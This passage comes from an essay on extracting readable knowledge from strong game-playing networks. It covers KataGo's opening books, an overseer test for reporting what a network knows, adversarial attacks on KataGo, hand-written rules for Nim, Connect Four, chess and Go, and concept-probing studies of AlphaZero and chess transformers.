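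KataGo built the 7 by 7 books by growing a tree of positions from the empty board. In each round it selected up to 64 positions to extend. For each one, it ran a search of about 15,000 visits and added the move it rated highest that was not yet in the book. It then banned that move and searched again with about 7,500 visits to find other promising moves. The bans forced it to examine moves that it would normally have searched only briefly, and this uncovered many mistakes. KataGo repeated the round many thousands of times.

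Building the 9 by 9 books took searches of up to 500,000 visits and a network trained for about three extra months on that board size. The latest edition appeared in February 2026. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), an announcement on a Go forum, the books contain millions of positions, and the compressed files are about 70 percent larger than the previous edition's.

Unlike the entries in an endgame table, those in the books can be wrong. When the 7 by 7 books came out, Wu (posting as lightvector) warned in *KataGo 7x7 Opening Books* that nothing in them was mathematically rigorous and that they might contain mistakes and blind spots. The main lines on 7 by 7 hardly changed even as the book grew fiftyfold, which suggests that most of them are right. On 8 by 8, KataGo's evaluations of important openings changed several times. On 9 by 9, the evaluations of some moves are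 uncertain as early as the second move of the game. The project describes these books as a compilation of a top program's opinions rather than a solution.

Those evaluations also depend on which network produces them. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* discusses an opening move on the 3-4 point, where the third line from one edge crosses the fourth line from another. Earlier networks rated the move poorly, but hundreds of millions of visits failed to refute it. The specially trained network then found a new reply for White that seems to win, though the analysis is not conclusive. A record of KataGo's knowledge that included "3-4 is playable" would have been accurate for the old network but not for its successor. Many positions deep in the tree also switched between winning and losing in the 2026 edition.

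The books record evaluations made after a great deal of search, so they don't isolate what the network knows by itself. They also cover a negligible fraction of the possible positions, even on a board with less than a quarter as many points as the full one. Like the endgame table, they give verdicts without reasons. KataGo's page shows a series of strange but apparently excellent moves and leaves the reader to work out why they are good.

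### An overseer that can answer anything

A question-answering system could supply the missing reasons without writing them all down in advance. In the 2021 discussion, the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi said this was basically the aim of Christiano's idea of universality. An overseer is a system that reports on another system, and a universal overseer should be able to tell people whatever they want to know about what the other system knows and will do.

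Christiano's formal version avoids asking for a list of beliefs. Roughly, it asks whether a person who has heard the overseer's answer would still learn anything from finding out what the other system believed. Let *X* be the quantity in question, such as 1 if a white group lives and 0 if it dies. Let *a* be the overseer's answer and *s* any reasonable reading of what the other system believes. The overseer passes if

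*E[X | a, s] = E[X | a]*

where *E* is the person's best estimate given the information after the bar. The equation has to hold for every question, not just for this group.

Suppose the overseer tells a person that the group has a 90 percent chance of living. She then learns that the Go network's estimate is 30 percent, and lowers her own to 60. The overseer fails, because the network evidently had information that the overseer left out. Now suppose the overseer had told her from the start that the network's estimate was 30 percent, that this estimate didn't account for a particular capture, and that the group's chance was therefore 90 percent. If this explanation convinces her, learning the network's estimate doesn't change her own, and the overseer passes the test for that question.

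This definition suits Ngo's objection fairly well, because it doesn't depend on one theory of what "know" means. It has to work for every reasonable reading of the system's beliefs, although someone still has to decide which readings are reasonable. It is also more lenient about mistakes than Filan's. An overseer that understood a position better than KataGo could pass without mentioning KataGo's error, unless someone asked what KataGo would play. Filan's challenger would have to know about the error.

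On-demand extraction reduces the amount that anyone has to read, but Shimi pointed to another limit, that someone still has to think of the right questions. He thought a complete transcript of the program's knowledge would probably be useless even to a professional, but that a professional could contribute a sense of where to look.

### When every answer raises more questions

The forum post *What was so great about Move 37* is a real request of this kind. It concerns a famous and surprising move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The post offers $50 for a thorough written explanation, or perhaps $100 for an extremely good one. The explanation could take up to eight hours to study, but ideally an ordinary reader of the forum would get something useful from it in half an hour. The post also asks whether anyone could understand the move without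 extensive brute-force search.

Kulveit (2022) observes in *Limits to Legibility* that a program like AlphaGo could easily present part of its reasoning, because a line from its search is just a sequence of board positions. The network's contribution is more like a feeling about how promising a position is, based on a huge number of earlier games. Kulveit considers this the more important part, and it is very hard to explain. Someone could modify the program to pick out a few sample continuations that agree with the network's evaluation. These might well convince a listener but would give only a superficial understanding of why the program evaluated the position as it did.

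A reader of *Limits to Legibility* replied that the program could generate sample lines on request instead of fixing them in advance. It would prompt the listener for an alternative move and play on from there. He uses chess programs this way, trying his own ideas until the solution to a puzzle makes sense. But he recognized that this takes much more computation than playing well, because one question can require an entire game, which is likely to raise more questions. In effect, the program shows only that the listener's alternative loses, and the listener has to work out which concept he was missing.

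Another reader thought this was harder in Go than in chess, because it often takes a hundred moves to see why a move was good or bad. KataGo can shorten the answer by giving the expected score, so a learner sees immediately that her move loses two points, though she may still want to know how it loses them.

A small example shows how fast the questions multiply. Suppose a learner asks about three moves that the program rejected. The program answers each with a single reply, and in each of the new positions she has three more ideas. After five rounds she has asked

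3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363

questions, and the longest lines are only ten moves long. After ten rounds the total is 88,572. Three ideas may be too few. On the 9 by 9 board, KataGo shows an early position in which White has 14 or 15 replies that all seem to be optimal. With 14 ideas at every turn, five rounds would take 579,194 questions.

People generalise, so they don't learn this way. Once the learner sees that two of her three ideas always fail for the same reason, she has only one question left to ask in each round. If she knew this from the start, five rounds would take five questions instead of 363. The number of questions therefore depends on how many positions a single reason covers. If the overseer offers only refutations, she has to find these reasons herself. If it could state them, the answers would be much shorter, but somebody would have to check that the stated reason affected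 the network's choice and wasn't just plausible.

Another reader argued that the search and the network are both far too big for anyone to read, so neither is more legible than the other. The reply was that search breaks up into lines that a person can read, and a program can prune the tree to a manageable size, whereas a piece of the network's arithmetic means nothing by itself. On this view, search already has the local legibility that Christiano asked for, which the network lacks.

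### How to measure completeness

None of the four targets comes with a test that says how much is still missing. There are three plausible measures, which can disagree.

Fidelity is the most direct test. A researcher gives the network and the extracted description the same positions, then measures how often their top moves match or how far apart their probabilities are. A commenter on Filan's post suggested the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what actually happens, so a perfect predictor scores 0.

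Fidelity has to be extremely high for two programs to play alike for a whole game. If a description matches the original on 99 percent of moves and its errors are independent, it has about a 22 percent chance of matching all 150 of the original's moves in a game. At 99.9 percent, the chance is about 86 percent. Some mismatches are harmless. Many positions in the endgames that Husna and Müller studied had several winning moves, and a description that picked a different one would have lower fidelity without losing the game. Two runs of the same search can also recommend different moves, so a description of the full program can't reasonably be expected to match it more often than the program matches itself.

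The choice of test positions matters at least as much. Researchers trying to solve small versions of Go have to consider very poor play by the losing side, and they find that AlphaZero-style networks can be highly inaccurate in the resulting positions, which self-play hardly ever produces. The network still evaluates these positions, and a description that matches it almost perfectly in ordinary games could be quite wrong about those evaluations.

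Elo answers a different need. Researchers build a program from the extracted statements, let it play a long match against the original, and convert the result into a rating gap. The expected share of the points for a program that is *d* points stronger is

*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

With a gap of 100 Elo points, the stronger player's expected score is 64 percent, and with a gap of 400 it is 91 percent. A match of 1,000 games would measure the gap only to within about 20 points either way, so "equally strong" always means equal within some margin.

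This measure usefully ignores details that don't affect the result, but it can also hide serious gaps in the statements. Each doubling of search may add 150 to 250 rating points, so a program missing 200 points' worth of knowledge could make up for it by searching twice as long. Both programs should therefore get the same amount of search, and ideally they should also play a match with none. Even then, a program with quite different knowledge could reach the same rating.

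The hardest test is predicting how the program will respond to a new strategy, which Filan said a successful challenger should know. One team would write down its predictions using only the extracted knowledge, and another would then invent a strategy that neither the program nor the first team had seen. Fidelity and Elo usually measure performance against familiar kinds of play, while this test can reveal beliefs that nobody thought to ask about.

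### The groups that KataGo thought were safe

KataGo had such a belief when Filan issued his challenge. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, describe finding it by training a second program only to beat KataGo. The attacker first makes a small living group in an area that KataGo is playing to control. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually takes away its liberties. KataGo continues to treat the ring as safe, and rates its chance of winning as very high, until it is too late to prevent the capture of dozens of stones.

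The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. It won by exploiting a weakness rather than by playing good Go in general. The method was simple enough for people to learn, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. Several other superhuman Go programs had a similar weakness.

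An Elo rating would not have revealed any of this. KataGo was rated far above any human, and the Elo formula predicts that an amateur will lose to it almost every time. Measuring fidelity on ordinary games would not have revealed it either, because these rings rarely occur in them. A set of statements could have omitted rings and still agreed with KataGo on nearly every move. A giant readable object would have exposed the error only if it contained the relevant positions, and an on-demand system only if someone had asked about a ring.

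The measures even conflict here. Go players know that a surrounded group without two eyes is in danger, whatever its shape. If people rebuilt KataGo from sensible statements like this, the new program might defend its ring-shaped groups correctly. That would make it harder to beat than the original but a less accurate description of it.

KataGo's developers added positions of this type to its training. In 2024, several members of the attacking team tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The attackers won 91 percent of their games against a KataGo network from the end of 2023, which had trained on the added positions, and 81 percent against a version that had gone through nine rounds of attack and retraining. The third defence was a transformer that the team had trained in case convolution was causing the weakness, and the attackers won 78 percent of their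 games against it. These figures may not apply to the transformers that KataGo introduced in August 2026, which have a different design and much more training.

Most of the successful new attacks were further variations on encirclement. By then everyone involved knew that KataGo misjudges large encircled groups, but they could not tell from this which encircled groups a retrained network would still misjudge. They had to train another attacker to find out.

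## How far game knowledge can be put into rules

Someone must write a list of statements before an attacker can expose its gaps. Two arguments from the 2021 discussion imply that nobody could write such a list for a strong Go network. The incompressibility argument is that the network's knowledge may have no description much shorter than its weights. The repetition argument is that the list would amount to a hand-written Go program, and people spent decades writing those with poor results. Simpler games and older programs provide a test of both arguments, because people have published the rules they used and how well those rules worked.

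### The incompressibility argument

Written out in steps, interstice's argument about the 20,000 coefficients is:

1. Much of what a strong network knows may consist of weighted sums of this kind.
2. The weights follow from no shorter principle.
3. A complete statement has to include the weights, because the network's play depends on them.
4. A complete statement would therefore be about as long as the network's own list of numbers, and would explain little more.

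He offered the first step as a possibility, without evidence from an actual network. The second step is hard to show for any list of numbers, because a list can look patternless until someone finds the pattern. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every list.

A useful description of game knowledge must be both short and quick to apply. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *The Game Is Not over Yet*, ask how far Go knowledge can be compressed. They start from OmegaGo, an imaginary program that consists of a table with one perfect move for each of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. At 592 bits per entry, the table would take up about 1.2 × 10¹⁷³ bits, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ particles. A program that tries every continuation is very short, but no computer could finish running it on a full board.

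A trained network meets both conditions fairly well. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen put the compressed size of a Leela Zero network at about 90 megabytes. As plain text, 90 million characters would fill about 110 books of 400 pages each. Strong but imperfect Go knowledge therefore fits on a few bookshelves, though in a form that nobody can read. Interstice doubted that a readable version could be much shorter.

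Donald Hobson, another commenter, suggested that some of the detail might depend on the random seed, which sets the arbitrary numbers that training starts from. Another seed would produce different details, so no principle of Go could explain them. Hobson also pointed out that it isn't clear what fully understanding even a simple program would involve, using a program for finding square roots as his example. A standard method replaces a guess *x* for the square root of *a* with (*x* + *a*/*x*)/2. If *a* is 2 and the first guess is 1.5, the next two guesses are 1.416667 and 1.414216, close to the true value of about 1.414214. Anyone with some mathematics can prove that the guesses keep improving. But the programmer may have stopped after five rounds only because five seemed enough, and no theorem about square roots explains that choice.

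Filan replied that ordinary training probably doesn't work quite like this. He thought he remembered that networks memorising random data learn at a different pace from normal ones. He saw better reason to believe that someone could train a top Go program without such arbitrary detail.

Another reply is that chance detail may not be knowledge at all. If two equally strong networks weight a feature at 0.31 and 0.34, the difference is unlikely to be a fact about Go, and a statement could say "about 0.3". To see how much precision a description can give up, suppose that 200 features are present in a position and that each weight is a number of points. Rounding every weight to the nearest tenth changes the total by a typical amount of

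√200 × 0.1/√12 ≈ 0.4 points.

Rounding to the nearest hundredth changes it by about 0.04 points, so most of the digits can be dropped, but the description still needs a line for every feature.

This reply can also discard too much. Two equally strong networks may differ because one reads ladders better and the other judges ko fights better, so throwing out everything on which they disagree would lose real knowledge from both. Filan also wanted a new program that plays just like the original. If a chance detail tips the network towards one of two equally good moves, a faithful copy needs that detail even though we learn nothing about Go from it.

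### The repetition argument

Ngo's remark about reviving GOFAI is shorter, but it also depends on several steps:

1. To cover all of a network's instincts, the statements must say what to do in every kind of position.
2. A computer that followed those statements would be a hand-written AI.
3. People have already tried to write such programs for tasks that depend on instinct, and the programs fell far short of skilled people.
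4. A new attempt would have no important advantage over the old ones.

The new attempt will therefore probably fail too. Ngo did not state the last step, but the argument depends on it, because a past failure is weak evidence if something important has changed.

Ngo made the remark after Filan had said that the propositions could be as modest as "do x in case y". Such propositions remove the need for deep principles, but they don't limit the number of cases. They also don't make the project different from GOFAI, whose programmers wrote many rules in this form. Filan replied that the task would need a massive heroic effort and that such efforts sometimes work, but he didn't dispute any of the four steps.

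Disputing the fourth step seems more promising. Programmers who wrote game-playing rules by hand had to get them from books, experts or their own experience. The same was true outside games, as in Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense. Someone who studies a Go network has a superhuman player that can evaluate any position and help check any proposed rule. Whether this advantage is large enough depends on why the old programs failed. Perhaps no manageable set of rules existed, perhaps people could not find one, or perhaps they found good rules that worked badly together.

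### Nim: one rule for everything

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete strategy in 1901. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counts the 1s in each column. The player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of 1s, and winning otherwise.

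Suppose the piles hold 3, 4 and 5 counters.

| Pile | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The middle column is odd, so the player to move can win by taking two counters from the pile of 3. This leaves piles of 1, 4 and 5, which makes every column even.

The proof is short. If every column is even, any move changes one pile and so leaves at least one column odd. If some columns are odd, the player picks a pile with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flips that pile's digit in every odd column, which makes all the columns even. The leftmost digit flipped goes from 1 to 0, so the pile gets smaller, as the rules require. When no counters are left, every column is even, so the player who keeps restoring this condition takes the last counter.

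A table for three piles of up to 1,000 counters would have just over a billion entries, and this one rule replaces all of them. Yet someone who saw only a list of losing positions, such as 1-4-5, 2-4-6, 3-4-7 and 3-5-6, might conclude that it had no short description, because the pattern is obvious only in binary. Some of a Go network's weights could also have a short description that is hard to see, so interstice's second step should remain a conjecture. Nim doesn't show that the step is false, because Nim's structure is unusually regular.

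### Connect Four: nine rules and a search

In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows. A disc falls to the lowest empty square in its column, and the first player to get four in a straight line wins. Allis (1988), in *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, proved that the player who moves first can always win by starting in the middle column.

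Allis calculated that Connect Four has at most 71 trillion positions. A full table of them would have needed at least 4 terabytes of storage, which was unrealistic in 1988. He instead gave his program, VICTOR, nine strategic rules and proved each one correct.

The most basic rule is Claimeven, under which Black always answers in the column White has just used. Counting rows from the bottom, White then gets the squares in rows 1, 3 and 5, and Black gets those in rows 2, 4 and 6. Every vertical and diagonal line of four includes a square in an even row, as do the horizontal lines in rows 2, 4 and 6. Claimeven alone therefore blocks 57 of White's 69 possible lines, leaving only the 12 horizontal lines in rows 1, 3 and 5.

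Claimeven applies the same idea to a single pair of empty squares, one in an odd row and the other directly above it. Black waits for White to take the lower square and then takes the upper one. This works only if White eventually runs out of moves elsewhere. Because the columns have an even number of squares, that will happen unless White threatens to complete a line on a square in an odd row.

Another rule, Baseinverse, can deal with lines in the bottom row. When two squares are both available at once, Black takes one if White takes the other, so White never holds both.

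The two rules are each correct by themselves, but they can conflict. Suppose Black is relying on Baseinverse for the bottom squares of columns a and b, and on Claimeven for the second square of column b. If White plays at the bottom of column b, Baseinverse requires a reply in column a and Claimeven requires one in column b, but Black has only one move.

Allis therefore worked out when each pair of rules can be used together. Nine rules give 45 pairings, including each rule with another instance of itself. To evaluate a position, VICTOR lists every way of applying the rules and marks which ones conflict. It then searches for a compatible set that blocks every line the opponent could still complete. If any line remains unblocked, VICTOR can draw no conclusion about the position.

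On six smaller boards, with four to six columns and four or six rows, VICTOR's rules were enough to show without search that Black can at least draw. For the empty 6 by 6 board, VICTOR listed 11 rule applications. When Allis looked into why these proofs worked, he found a much simpler strategy that covers every board with up to six columns and any even number of rows.

With six columns, Black's strategy is to answer any move in the two leftmost or two rightmost columns by playing in the same column. The first time White plays in either middle column, Black replies in the other middle column. After that, Black answers a move in a middle column by playing in the same column, or in the other middle column if that one is full.

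Black gets every even-row square in the outer columns and at least one of the two middle squares in every odd row. A horizontal line of four on this board has to cross both middle columns, so White can't complete one in an odd row. Every horizontal line of four in an even row, and every diagonal one, includes an even-row square in an outer column, which Black holds. White can't get four in a row vertically because Black's replies keep blocking her.

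This is encouraging for extraction because a program built from readable rules produced a proof, which its programmer turned into a strategy shorter and more general than his original rules. It helped a great deal that he could understand every line of the proof.

On the standard board, the rules showed that Black can at least draw if White starts outside the middle column. They could not settle the game when White starts in the middle, so Allis added a search. VICTOR built trees of around 10,000 positions and applied the nine rules to each position. It first explored the lines where settling the fewest further positions would give a result. If it still had no answer, it picked the most promising move and built another tree from there. The four winning variations took about 350 hours of computation, and the whole project took more than 1,000, partly because of hardware problems and wrong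 choices of variation.

Some of those wrong choices were Allis's own. In one variation, he preferred a different second move for White from the one VICTOR recommended. A long search showed that VICTOR's move wins, while his lets Black at least draw. Two expert players had also felt that Black could at least draw the whole game. So even the person who wrote all the rules could not always predict the results of the rules and the search.

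The winning lines form a database of about half a million positions. With this database and its rules, VICTOR can play quickly and always win as White. The database is tiny compared with 71 trillion positions, but this comparison overstates how much the rules save, because a player with a winning strategy needs to know only the positions that her own moves allow. Tromp writes in *John's Connect Four Playground* that James Allen announced a solution 15 days before Allis did. Allis reports that Allen's program used brute force and checked about 6 billion positions. Tromp later built a database of every position after eight moves, which took about 40,000 hours of computation.

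Allis started with four simple rules and added others when VICTOR failed on positions he thought it should be able to solve. Some of the additions made VICTOR much stronger, but the last two covered special situations and probably made little difference. Allis expected most further rules to be equally narrow, so he stopped looking for them. He found that the hardest positions depended on tactical threats, which VICTOR had to find by search. This matters for the incompressibility argument because knowledge of Connect Four seems to consist of a few very general rules and many narrow exceptions, at least in the terms Allis used. He was still optimistic that more knowledge would reduce the search, and suggested that a future program might derive the rules automatically.

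### Chess endgames: perfect data, but few readable rules

An endgame table looks like an ideal source of rules because its results are exact and a computer can check any proposed rule against every position. Players already had good rules for the simplest endings. For example, suppose White has a king and a pawn against a lone king, and White's king is too far away to matter. If it is White's turn and the pawn needs *n* moves to promote, Black's king can catch the pawn only if the king is at most *n* moves from the promotion square.

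For example, a white pawn on a4 needs four moves to reach a8. A black king on e4 is also four moves from a8. After the pawn advances to a5, a6 and a7, the king has reached b7 and can capture the new queen on a8. A king on f4 is five moves away and arrives too late.

This rule doesn't apply if White's king can help the pawn or get in the black king's way. Players then need further rules about which king controls the squares in front of the pawn, with exceptions for pawns on the edge of the board. Yet king and pawn against king is one of the smallest endings in chess. If mirror images are counted once, the pawn can be on 24 squares and each king on at most 64. Either side may be about to move, so there are at most 24 × 64 × 64 × 2 = 196,608 positions.

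Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, said that a good set of rules must fall within the "human window", meaning that using it takes no more memory or calculation than a person can manage. A large endgame table requires too much memory, and an exhaustive search requires too much calculation.

Ross Quinlan used endings with a rook against a knight to develop ID3, a program that learns decision trees from examples. A decision tree is a series of questions about a position that leads to a verdict. Quinlan's trees were accurate, but chess experts could not follow their reasoning. Alen Shapiro got more readable results by working with chess experts to divide an ending into smaller problems, then having a program learn a small tree for each. Computed data made the trees accurate, but their readability depended on people first supplying suitable concepts.

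The ending with two bishops against a knight was harder. Many analysts had believed that the knight could hold out in a well-known defensive position, until a computer table showed that the bishops generally win. John Roycroft, a specialist in endgame studies, tried to learn how they win but did not arrive at a complete set of rules. These attempts suggest that, besides a perfect source of answers, a person needs concepts that group many positions together, which an endgame table doesn't provide.

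### Hand-written Go programs

The full Go board has neither an exact table nor a set of proven rules like Allis's. The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program by David Fotland, shows what people could do without them. It won the United States computer Go competitions in 1988, 1991 and 1992. Fotland (1993), in *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go*, gives the size of its main parts:

| Part of the program | Size |
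|---|---|
| Go-playing code | about 30,000 lines |
| Rules that suggest moves | about 200 |
| Library of standard corner sequences | over 36,000 moves |
| Patterns covering 8 by 8 points | over 700, with over 4,000 moves |

The patterns look a lot like Filan's "do x in case y". Each one specifies which points must be black, white or empty, and suggests a sequence of moves. It can include conditions, such as that a certain stone must be alive or have at least two liberties. But the program can use a pattern that requires a living stone only if other code works out whether the stone is alive. Fotland needed about 1,500 lines of code to judge whether stones were connected, and another 2,400 to analyse eyes.

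The program also had text attached to each of its move-suggesting rules, so it could give reasons for its moves, which made it far more readable than KataGo in this respect. But it was ranked at only 13 kyu. Kyu grades count down to 1 as players improve, and dan grades are higher still, so an ordinary club player could beat it.

Fotland wrote the Go-playing part himself, working part time for 10 years. If he worked half time throughout, that is about 5 person-years, or 9,000 hours. Little of that time can have gone into typing in known sequences. With his editor he could enter about 400 corner moves an hour, so all 36,000 would have taken about 90 hours, or 1 percent of the total. Most of it must have gone into deciding how a program should recognise and evaluate situations that a Go book describes in a few words.

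The program improved over the following years, but a strong player could still exploit it. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) describes a 1998 game in which Müller, a 6 dan amateur, gave it a handicap of 29 stones and still won by six points. The usual maximum is nine stones. A few months later the same program won the Ing Cup, a leading tournament for Go programs.

Müller judged most of the program's moves to be quite reasonable. It lost because it made just enough mistakes and kept fighting a stronger opponent on even terms instead of protecting its huge lead. Müller killed one of its large groups by exploiting a hidden dependency between two eye areas that both seemed safe. This is the same kind of problem as the conflict between Claimeven and Baseinverse, where two judgements are sound separately but not together.

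GNU Go, a free program of the same type, had similar trouble. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* describes it as rules, heuristics and decision trees written by experts, with a module for each area of the game. According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, its developers added a pattern whenever they found a tactical mistake, but the patterns began to interact unpredictably and made the program weaker. Allis could examine all 45 pairings of his nine rules, but a library of 700 patterns has about 245,000. Go patterns also usually have exceptions, so nobody can prove in advance which of two conflicting patterns should prevail.

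Wikipedia's *Computer Go* notes that knowledge-based programs had pronounced weaknesses and gained almost nothing from faster machines. Even before neural networks took over, they lost their lead to programs that relied much less on human knowledge. The newer programs evaluated a position by playing many random games from it and counting how often each side won. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen report that this method, combined with tree search, reached a strong amateur level.

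This history strongly supports Ngo's claim that writing down Go instincts is difficult. It is weaker evidence that the task is impossible however much work goes into it, because Fotland had no superhuman player to correct him and, if he worked half time, spent only half of Filan's minimum of 10 person-years.

### Stockfish's two evaluations

Hand-written knowledge did much better in chess. For years Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, evaluated positions with a function written by people. According to the Stockfish project's description, quoted in the Lichess post *SF wiki exploration*, experts built the function from chess concepts, then tested and tuned it with the project's own testing system. The neural network that replaced it works from basic inputs such as the positions of the pieces.

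The Stockfish project puts its hand-written evaluation function about 250 Elo points behind its network. Under the Elo formula, a program using the hand-written function would score about 19 percent against one using the network. Stockfish runs the same kind of search with either evaluation, so the gap mainly reflects the difference between the two.

Even so, the older function was very strong. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user reports that Stockfish 16 still ranked among the top 14 or 15 chess programs with its network removed. That test was informal, but chess programs had overtaken the best human players long before they used neural networks. The third step of the repetition argument is therefore false for chess, at least when a program can combine its written knowledge with a fast search. Go programmers had less to gain from search. Many Faces looked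 at fewer than 100 positions before each move, while a chess program on a personal computer of the time could look at 100,000.

Stockfish's old evaluation function combined features that chess players understand, such as weaknesses in the pawn structure, with numbers that the developers had tuned by playing test games. The numbers didn't follow from any principle of chess, but people could read them and knew what each one referred to.

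The developers removed the function in July 2023. In their explanation, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they said it was probably the best of its class but no longer important to the program's strength. It made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code. They had kept it through five releases, partly because they hoped it would lead to new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it led to neither. By the end, Stockfish used it only in positions nearly decided by a large difference in material, where its speed was useful.

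The timestamp on *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) dates the removal to 11 July. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) shows the developers cleaning up the remaining code two days later. The project's description dates the removal slightly too late, to August.

The remaining 250 points could represent knowledge that no one can put into words, or knowledge that people could state easily but had never discovered. The rating gap alone can't distinguish between the two. To tell them apart, someone would have to extract rules from the network, add them to the hand-written function, and measure how much of the gap they closed.

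### Why rules read from a network might do better

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen give two reasons why programming human expertise failed in Go. People don't know exactly how they play, and often explain a move by saying that it felt right. And when they can state their rules, the rules grow in number and begin to contradict each other.

A trained network helps most with the first problem. Fotland checked his program with about 400 beginners' problems and about 100 games against itself. A researcher with a network can have it evaluate a million positions. She can also move one stone and see how the evaluation changes, which isn't possible with a record of an old game. If a proposed rule agrees with the network in all of 10,000 randomly chosen positions, she can be 95 percent confident that it disagrees in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 positions of that kind. The test gives no assurance about unusual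 positions, such as those with the ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudged.

The researcher can also use the network to resolve contradictions between rules. When two rules recommend different moves, she can check which move the network rates higher, then collect many similar cases to find out when each rule should take priority. GNU Go's developers had no comparable way to settle such conflicts. But each exception she finds becomes another rule, and the total could keep growing as it did in Connect Four. No evidence yet shows whether the list of exceptions for a Go network would level off at thousands or at many millions.

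Fotland also tried something close to automatic extraction. His program played through professional games, and whenever it had not considered the professional's move, it saved the surrounding 8 by 8 area as a new pattern. This was much less useful than he had expected. Many of the moves belonged to difficult fights that didn't fit into an 8 by 8 area, and others depended on reading far ahead and had little to do with the local arrangement of stones. The patterns therefore could not capture why the professionals' moves were good. Quinlan's trees had a similar problem even though his data were perfect.

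For this reason, the network's value as a referee doesn't fully answer Ngo. The network can check a rule only after someone has found terms to state it in. Researchers can take these terms from existing chess and Go theory, or have language models write candidate motifs (yes-or-no properties of a position). The network may also have developed useful concepts during training, which game records and endgame tables don't contain. If people can identify those concepts in the network's internal activity, they will have an advantage that the programmers who wrote Many Faces and GNU Go lacked.

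## What has been extracted from strong chess and Go networks

Concepts that players have already named are the easiest to look for inside a network. If a network that has never seen a human game uses ideas such as material and king safety, people can state part of its knowledge in familiar terms. Ideas that no player has named are harder to find, and even harder to put into words.

### Concepts that players already had

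McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the chess version of AlphaZero for such ideas. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. For example, "the player to move has both bishops" returns 1 or 0, and "material" returns a score. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, and they wrote another 116.

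Researchers ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network and recorded the activity after each of its 20 blocks. They trained a linear probe for each concept at each block, which predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the activity, and scored it on 30,000 new positions. Probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network predicted many of the concepts poorly, so training must have made those concepts readable.

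Accuracy in reading concepts from AlphaZero began to rise quickly about 32,000 steps into a training run of 1 million. In the trained network, it usually climbed through the first ten blocks and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks are either choosing a move or computing something that wasn't on their list of concepts. Some concepts, such as Stockfish's measure of threats, eventually became harder to read as the network grew stronger. The team also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without using a list of concepts, but most of the patterns in the later blocks remain unexplained.

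A successful probe shows that information is available, but the network may not use it. To get closer to what AlphaZero uses, the team fitted its value output with a formula made only of human concepts:

*v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)*

Each *c* is a concept, each *w* is a fitted weight, and tanh keeps the total between −1 and 1. When the concepts were only the differences in the number of each piece, the weights settled close to the values beginners learn, such as 9 pawns for a queen. With broader concepts, material mattered early in training, and mobility and king safety became important later.

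Kramnik watched early versions of AlphaZero play each other before he had seen the other results, and his account of what the network learned first was much the same as the one from the fit to its output. The version from step 16,000 lost all 100 of its games to the version from step 32,000, which he attributed to how crudely the earlier version valued the pieces. He thought the main difference between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety.

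The study also supports Hobson's suggestion that some of a network's detail depends on the random seed. In the Ruy Lopez, a heavily analysed chess opening, many players now consider Black's two main third moves, one by a knight and one by a pawn, equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different seeds. Two of the networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. These preferences therefore probably reflect nothing about chess itself. A faithful copy of a network would still need to include them, but they are easy to state.

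In 2022, Nicholas Tomlin and colleagues presented a collection of 10,000 Go games with written comments and took their concepts from the words players used in them. They trained linear probes to predict, from a network's activity, whether the comment on a position would mention a term such as ko. The probes worked to some extent on two networks, one trained to imitate people and one trained by reinforcement learning. Unlike in AlphaZero's chess network, the concepts were easiest to predict from the later layers. But comments are a less exact target than computed functions, because a commentator may not mention a ko that every reader can see.

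### Six concepts on an unfamiliar board

A probe might succeed because the network represents a general concept, such as a strong knight, or because it was trained on many similar positions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tried to separate these possibilities using Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces before the game. The rules of movement stay the same, but memorised openings no longer help.

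Researchers studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. They chose six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away. The examples from standard chess came from a published set of 1,500 test positions. For Chess960, expert players labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept.

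On standard chess, the best of the paper's three kinds of probe was right 77 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the concept. This probe, trained on standard positions, was on average about 8 percentage points less accurate when tested on Chess960. Its accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent for knight outposts and from 77.2 to 72.9 percent for control of the centre. The paper's summary gives the drop as 10 to 20 percent, but its detailed results show drops of between 1 and 12 points across all three kinds of probe.

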